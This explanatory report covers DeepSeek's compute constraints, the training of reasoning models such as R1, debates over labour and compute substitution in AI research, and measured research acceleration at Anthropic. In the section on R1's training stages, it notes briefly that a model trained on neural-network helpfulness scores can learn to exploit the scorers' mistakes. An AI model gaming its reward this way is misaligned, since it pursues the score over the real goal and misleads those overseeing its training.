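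DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was not money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips", though he has an obvious interest in seeing the controls lifted. DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026 and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for V4-Pro's high price and limited availability, according to Sultan and Baptista (2026) in *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices*. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers later in the year. US controls help Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, but separate restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can produce.

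DeepSeek's prices since then are mixed evidence about its chip supply. The company made a 75% price cut permanent in May, without saying whether it had received more chips. By July it planned to double its rates at peak hours, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). The Indian Express' *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* reports that the company announced price rises for both V4 models in August. Peak pricing suggests that serving capacity is scarce at busy times. But Anthropic has also run short of capacity without facing export controls, so the controls are probably only part of the explanation.

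### DeepSeek's V4 models and the lag behind the frontier

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as for DeepSeek-V3 but only about a quarter as many as for Llama 3.1 405B. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier models, training compute would have risen more than eightfold in the 16 months between the two DeepSeek models. The slower growth is consistent with a chip shortage, but DeepSeek may also have preferred to spend its compute on experiments or post-training.

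Meanwhile, DeepSeek's engineers kept reducing the compute and memory needed to serve users. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro uses 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 uses when working with a million tokens of text. DeepSeek also tested a new way of moving data to and from the model's experts while the chips calculate. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, it made serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives did. Such engineering makes export controls on the connection speed between chips less effective, but it can't fully make up for a shortage of chips.

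*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model whose main cache takes up 890 bytes per token. A million tokens therefore fit into 0.9 gigabytes, whereas DeepSeek-V3's method would need about 70 at two bytes per number. In DeepSeek's own tests before post-training, the new model roughly matched V4-Pro. If all 16 billion of its active parameters took part in training, its 45 trillion tokens required about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek partly credits better data, and says that post-training used no new algorithms, only more and better tasks. It still names compute, storage and bandwidth as the main obstacle to cheaper deployment.

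DeepSeek estimates from V4-Pro's reasoning scores that the model is about three to six months behind the leading ones, or 3.5 to 7 ECI points at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Both estimates compare released models, so they miss any lead American laboratories have with unreleased ones. The gap also varies by task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* claims that its model matches closed models on several standard tests of AI agents but falls behind on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

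Nobody knows how far DeepSeek would have got with unrestricted chips, so a short lag behind the leading companies doesn't show that the export controls have failed. Catching up probably takes less compute for experiments than leading does, so a company could stay a few months behind for years without having enough chips to take the lead.

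## Reasoning models: a new training method that spread within months

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than four weeks after DeepSeek-V3, and built it on the same pre-trained network. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, before it answers. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3. At their recent pace, the best models take almost six months to gain that much.

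OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. At first, the new training step took little compute compared with pre-training. But it created a lasting demand for chips, because reasoning models write more tokens for each answer and so need more compute to produce it.

### From a prompt to a training method

A Transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so a model that has to answer immediately can't calculate much. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can use them in later steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that models solved more problems when the prompt included a few worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that even the instruction "Let's think step by step" helped.

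Prompting leaves the model unchanged. In the same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned the idea into a training loop called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). A model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the researchers trained the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* mentions reports that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models since 2023. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, except that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek published far more detail about R1.

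### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without giving it examples of good reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training used mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers software could check, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running submitted code on prepared tests. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another for separating its reasoning from its answer.

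The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each problem. It then calculates an advantage A for each answer i from its reward r:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for accuracy, which is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, normally needs a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves compute.

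To keep one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would generate answer i, divided by the probability under the version that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good answer's probability by more than the fraction ε does not increase the objective further. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for that difference.

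Each training step used 512 answers to 32 problems, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. Its answers grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and answer length jumped.

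R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and was weak at writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the pre-trained network on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. It selected the best answers from the resulting model, mixed them with general material and trained on the mixture. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
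4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so the last stage used neural networks to score helpfulness. DeepSeek found that longer training on these scores could teach the model to exploit the networks' mistakes, and used the scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The method therefore works most reliably where a program can check the answer.

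### Compute at the time of answering

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^13 operations and a 10,000-token answer takes twenty times as many. Writing a billion 10,000-token answers would take more than a fifth of the compute that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A user can also have a model attempt a problem several times and use the most common answer. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, this raised R1-Zero's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% and took 16 times the compute.

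Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across the models and benchmarks in the study, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. The two seem to contribute about equally, so a tenfold gain would be the product of about a threefold gain from each. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The extended answers also used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which offsets part of the saving.

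The gains also vary by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped a great deal in competition mathematics but very little in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken.

### Four months to the first rival

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
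|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google | 21 January 2025 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (not a reasoning model) | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 |

Developers adopted reasoning training even faster than Muon, which had taken nine months. R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview, and Anthropic's first reasoning model appeared a little over five months after o1-preview. These intervals would be more than two years longer if counted from STaR. In its trend analysis, Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, a simplification that reflects how common the method had become.

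Developers could move quickly because they already had pre-trained models. Some also skipped much of the reinforcement learning by training on another model's reasoning. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Epoch AI estimates that the model's reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's output, and its reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the pre-training compute.

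### What limited the first reasoning models

R1's reinforcement learning was cheap too. Epoch AI reports an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 operations and $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pre-training DeepSeek-V3. This may be too high, because even if every answer had reached the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated only 0.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of what the estimate assumes. Generating those tokens and training on them would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 2% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. R1's own two rounds of reinforcement learning would add to that, but probably not enough to reach the reported estimate.

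In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers could still make huge gains by spending $1 million on reasoning training instead of $100,000. OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to reasoning training, and released o3 four months after o1. No company could have scaled up pre-training that fast, because pre-training already used most of the compute available for a single model.

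A lack of pre-training compute probably did hold the method back in earlier years. GRPO learns nothing about accuracy from a group of 16 wrong answers, because they all receive the same reward. At the start of training, DeepSeek's model answered correctly 15.6% of the time on average. If it had that success rate on every problem, 93% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups would, and nearly all the compute would be wasted. Real problems vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows why reinforcement learning needs a fairly capable model to begin with.

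Problems that are too easy are just as useless. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups contain only correct answers. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems and, increasingly, of training environments. Each environment combines a task, software for the model to work in and a way to check the result. For example, it might consist of a buggy program and tests that a correct fix would pass.

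Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* argued in May 2025 that the supply of useful environments was the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. If people had to build most environments by hand, their labour would continue to slow progress, but if AI systems could generate them, compute would largely become the limit again. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments. This shows strong demand for environments, but not how much of the work of building them AI systems do.

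GPT-5 also suggests that the size of the final training run was not the main limit. Transformer reports that its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations if it had been a hundred times larger than its predecessor, as earlier GPT generations were. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. In a rough illustration, spending $2 million on reasoning training instead of the older kind of post-training allows a model to reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training rather than $200 million.

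Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new training to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the experiment compute and the post-training data. Experiments take longer on a bigger model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly in coding. Its total spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute overall to develop than GPT-4.5. These are outsiders' inferences, but they fit Redwood's account. In 2025 the limit on progress was probably the supply of environments and experiments rather than compute for the final run.

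### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration of 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The scores rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although the slopes give 85%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

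Reasoning models seem to have arrived too late to explain the change. The best estimate for its date is 8 April 2024, and the 90% interval ends on 19 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview.

But the method forces the two lines to meet, so it dates the change too early if scores jump suddenly. Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models, which gained 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, that line meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Reasoning models could therefore have caused the whole acceleration, even though the estimated break is in April.

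Models of the same size also differ by about as much as the jump. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The one trained to reason at length scored 5.7 points higher than the other. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends on four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of the measures, and separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted those three best. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

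Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole acceleration, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. The best score among them barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), but it reached 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. More than half of that rise came by 24 September 2024, too early for developers to have trained the models behind it on o1's output. Some later models may have benefited from such training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 may have, because it did so well in mathematics.

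The year before Claude 3 Opus was flat partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals, and both scores have intervals several points wide. Still, the most plausible reading is that reasoning training produced a jump of about five points and much of the faster growth that followed, while better data and other post-training had already started to speed up progress.

### The expected slowdown

Several forecasters expected the rapid gains to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold a year at a rate of ten times every four months, while total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training could catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, after which its compute could grow no faster than the total. Redwood thought AI companies could increase reinforcement learning to about 30 times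 what o3 had used, and that progress might slow after that. In September, Epoch AI wrote that the growth probably could not last much more than another year.

OpenAI's published charts gave some reason to expect a slowdown. *How well does RL scale* points out that raising accuracy on an AIME test from about 26% to 88% took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, or a tenfold increase for about every 15 percentage points. With compute growing fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four, so progress from reinforcement learning would be five times slower unless the methods improved.

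*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, made a similar forecast. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The essay estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of compute.

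The ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026. The best score rose by 12.4 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it had risen by about another 11 points by mid-September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 166. That is a rate of 14 to 15 points a year, slightly faster than in 2025. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the record would have been about 160. Extending the trend line fitted to models up to June gives almost exactly 166.

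Progress was less smooth than the trend suggests. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, and no model released in July or August beat it. By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. This was within the range Epoch AI expected, though it might have looked like the start of the slowdown.

Time horizons give less clear evidence. Globaia reports a METR estimate of about 17 hours for April 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. One commenter on the essay argued that growth in a stricter horizon, which requires success 80% of the time, had already returned to its earlier rate after o3. Another replied that the slowdown was not as clear in the usual 50% horizon, and wanted more data.

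It is also unclear whether reasoning training has already reached the share of compute at which forecasters expected progress to slow. Epoch AI's estimates imply that reinforcement learning took between 9% and 50% of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Grok 4 scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, so devoting a lot of compute to this stage didn't guarantee a lead. Leading companies may since have reached a similar share and kept improving through better algorithms and environments. Epoch AI raised this possibility in its original forecast. AI assistance with research could also have offset a slowdown, since METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The early 2026 forecast allows for a slowdown as late as 2027, so it could still prove right.

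## Whether researchers can substitute for compute: estimates from AI laboratories

A laboratory without enough chips for its experiments could try to compensate with more labour, either by hiring researchers or by running AI agents that do research. Extra researchers can plan tests more carefully and drop weak ideas sooner, but they still need chips to test the ideas that remain. The first study to estimate how well labour replaces compute at leading AI companies produced two opposing results.

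### The elasticity of substitution

Let K be experiment compute and L research labour. Economists often combine two such inputs with the constant-elasticity production function, which here gives total research effort F:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between zero and one, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. (When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

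Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, so research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times its starting level.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
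| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below one, the two are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. If it is above one, they are substitutes, and adding researchers can increase research effort without limit. The difference is modest for a laboratory that doubles its staff, but it could be enormous if AI systems multiply research labour a hundredfold.

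If compute had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, ten times the labour would raise effort only 1.6-fold at an elasticity of one. Algorithmic progress may also rise by less than effort, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

### Inferring the elasticity from wages and chip prices

A company that wants to get a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible will choose its inputs so that

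K/L = (γ/(1−γ))^σ × (w/p)^σ

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and fourfold at an elasticity of 2. An economist can therefore estimate σ from how strongly companies respond when relative prices change.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, from 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI. They based compute prices on the rental rates of the chips each company probably had at the time. The best wage data came from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI. They estimated other wages from job advertisements,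 salary websites and news reports.

Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than the ratio of wages to compute prices. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour would raise research effort about 4.6-fold with compute held fixed.

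The alternative estimate assumes that research needs experiments close to the size of the best current models. What matters then is not the amount of research compute but how many frontier-sized experiments it can pay for:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier model, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

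### Why one assumption reverses the answer

The same history can support both conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and in response a laboratory with a constant staff uses a hundred times as much research compute. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so the elasticity of substitution is two.

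If frontier models also grew a hundredfold, the laboratory could run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before, and each would cost ten times as much relative to a researcher's wage. The ratio of experiments to researchers would stay the same despite the price rise, so the elasticity would be zero. This result differs from the earlier one only because it assumes that useful experiments must grow with frontier models.

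The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute. E is therefore the same in every year and at every company, and headcount is the only quantity in the frontier version that can respond to prices. The near-zero estimate is in effect based on the finding that headcount hardly varied with relative wages once training compute was taken into account, not on any observed change in the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

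The headcounts also include product and operations staff. This is not a problem if researchers remained a constant share of employees, but that seems doubtful for OpenAI, which became a large consumer business after releasing ChatGPT.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline is right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimated elasticity. It changes the estimate a great deal, which seems to count against the baseline. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable is also part of what the equation is meant to explain, and the estimate could have changed even if the baseline were correct.

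They repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Version | Baseline | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the baseline is less stable than that suggests. In one version the elasticity of substitution is slightly below one, and the estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is compatible with either substitutes or complements. Still, an elasticity just below one would hardly limit research in practice, because at 0.89 with equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is about 300 times the starting level.

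The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the rental price. If chips were scarce, that price would understate their worth to a laboratory. The data end in 2024, before AI agents did much research, so both estimates describe human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and says it remains unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute.

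*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, but this describes how well some research tasks can substitute for others, not how well researchers can substitute for compute. The model leaves out experiment compute, though Tadepalli notes that it could be a strong complement to labour.

### What OpenAI spends on experiments

The assumption that research compute equals a third of training compute comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI examined similar reports in more detail. According to those reports, OpenAI's compute costs that year were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which would make actual research spending $2 billion and raise the ratio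 to two-thirds.

Because it is also unclear where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI combines them into a single figure of $5 billion for R&D compute. Final training runs took only about a tenth of that, and GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that tenth. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of around $400 million. If everything except final runs counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training, rather than a third as much.

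If an error in the ratio were the same every year, it would not affect either elasticity, because it would change all the observations by the same factor. But the ratio may well have changed since 2014, and Denain and Wu compare companies without showing how the ratio changed over time at any of them.

These budgets show that experiments are expensive and that companies consider them worth paying for. They are evidence that compute has a large weight in research, but they don't show that the elasticity is low, because estimating it requires knowing how the budget changes when prices do.

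R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to half in 2025, as OpenAI used more of its chips to serve users. The amount of compute available for research still grew. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### The compute behind published innovations

Adding up the compute used to develop successful methods is another way to estimate how large experiments have to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates the total number of operations in all the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips used.

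About half of the innovations took less compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and didn't need a full training run to show that they worked. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across chips, used few operations but about 590 times as much hardware capacity as the Transformer.

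Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his totals leave out unpublished failed experiments and often the later tests showing that a method worked in large models. They also exclude post-training and whatever closed laboratories keep secret. His figures cover the compute used to introduce an idea, but not the compute a developer needs to find out which of many published ideas are worth using.

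The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations in 2028, when the median hardware capacity would be about 1,000 H100s. With good utilisation, those chips would need about a month for the work. A company with 100,000 of them could run a hundred such projects at once, and if one in twenty succeeded, it would find about five useful methods a month.

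A growth rate of 2.5-fold a year lies between Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions. Their baseline doesn't require experiments to get larger, while their alternative has them growing as fast as frontier training runs, about fivefold a year. But an assumption in between doesn't give an elasticity in between. In the earlier example, suppose useful experiments grew tenfold while frontier models grew a hundredfold. Cheaper compute would exactly offset the experiments' larger size, so their price relative to wages would not change. The laboratory would run ten times as many experiments for reasons unrelated to price, so the elasticity could not be inferred from its choices. Barnett's trend is fairly close to this case, so even better data on past spending might not be enough to estimate the elasticity.

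### How labour could stretch a fixed stock of chips

Researchers might get around a shortage of compute by learning more from small experiments. Tom Davidson made this argument about export controls, and it applies here too. However, in Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate by a fixed factor increases the number of useful experiments but leaves the elasticity of substitution unchanged. To change it, extra labour would have to make extrapolation better, so that next year's experiments could be smaller relative to the frontier than this year's.

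Barnett's data offer some support for relying on small tests, since the experiments behind published innovations shrank by about half each year relative to frontier training runs. This may partly reflect what academic researchers could afford. Other results are evidence against relying on them. The Chinchilla correction was almost invisible below 10^20 operations, and Muon's advantage over AdamW changed with model size and tuning.

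Better researchers might also choose better experiments. If one test in twenty works and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips produce four times as many successes. Perfect judgement would make every test succeed, so the gain in this example can't exceed twentyfold. Whitfill and Wu mention careful selection of experiments as a reason to expect substitution, but they don't test it, and they model all labour as equally good. AI agents also may not be able to supply this judgement yet. OpenAI's researchers still rate themselves as better than agents at choosing promising ideas, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

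If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, researchers can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. But the developer will probably use the same method to train a better frontier model, and an experiment of a fixed size relative to that model then takes as much compute as before. For this reason, Whitfill and Wu don't count algorithmic improvements as increasing the number of frontier experiments. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for research only if tests at a fixed level of capability remain informative as the frontier advances.

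Reducing waste avoids this problem. Denain and Wu note that chips used for experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, and engineers or AI agents could recover some of it. If chips ran at 20% of their peak speed, better engineering could make them at most five times faster. There is little evidence of large gains so far. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind that designs algorithms, but its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by only 1%.

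Recent experience at OpenAI fits more than one of these explanations. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and OpenAI linked the rise to its coding agents. OpenAI's compute was also growing, so the agents may not have caused the whole rise. The company also cautioned that compute availability may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run.

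### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported a more direct attempt to compare labour, compute and AI agents. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. The survey covered 101 people, according to the Russian report.

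At face value, the answers mean that a 30% cut in compute would hurt a team about as much as a 40% cut in staff. If the production function has an elasticity of one, this gives compute a weight of 0.59, and the agents would raise the team's research effort by about 23%. But the same answers also fit an elasticity of 0.5, with the agents adding 26%, or of 2, with them adding 22%. The survey therefore shows roughly how much researchers value each input, but provides almost no information about how well one replaces the other.

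Even as valuations, the answers are weak evidence. Nobody had to give up chips or colleagues, and few researchers are likely to have seen what happens when a team suddenly loses 40% of its members. Teams that have reorganised their work around agents would also find three months without them disruptive, which could make the agents seem more valuable than they would be to a team that had never used them. A single team can draw on results from the rest of the company, so its members may underestimate the harm from a company-wide cut in compute. Agents also run on chips, and it is unclear whether respondents counted those chips as part of the team's compute. OpenAI's staff were also valuing a product their employer sells.

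*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Researchers would then not have to guess why companies bought the amounts they did. The experiment would be expensive, although a laboratory could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour.

The easiest method that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling is too small to distinguish the main possibilities. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could reliably tell those apart. A tenfold increase in researchers would multiply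 effort by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively, a much clearer difference, but hardly any manager has experienced such an increase with compute held fixed.

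## Research with AI at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: the measured change in pace

Nobody has run an experiment that gives some research teams far more labour while holding their compute fixed. But AI agents have recently let researchers at the leading companies do much more coding and analysis. If extra labour were useless without more compute for experiments, this should have had little effect on the pace of progress unless that compute also rose. The pace at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled.

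### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

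Anthropic shared measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, its own analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. It also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

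METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

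After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some of the team disagreed with the estimate.

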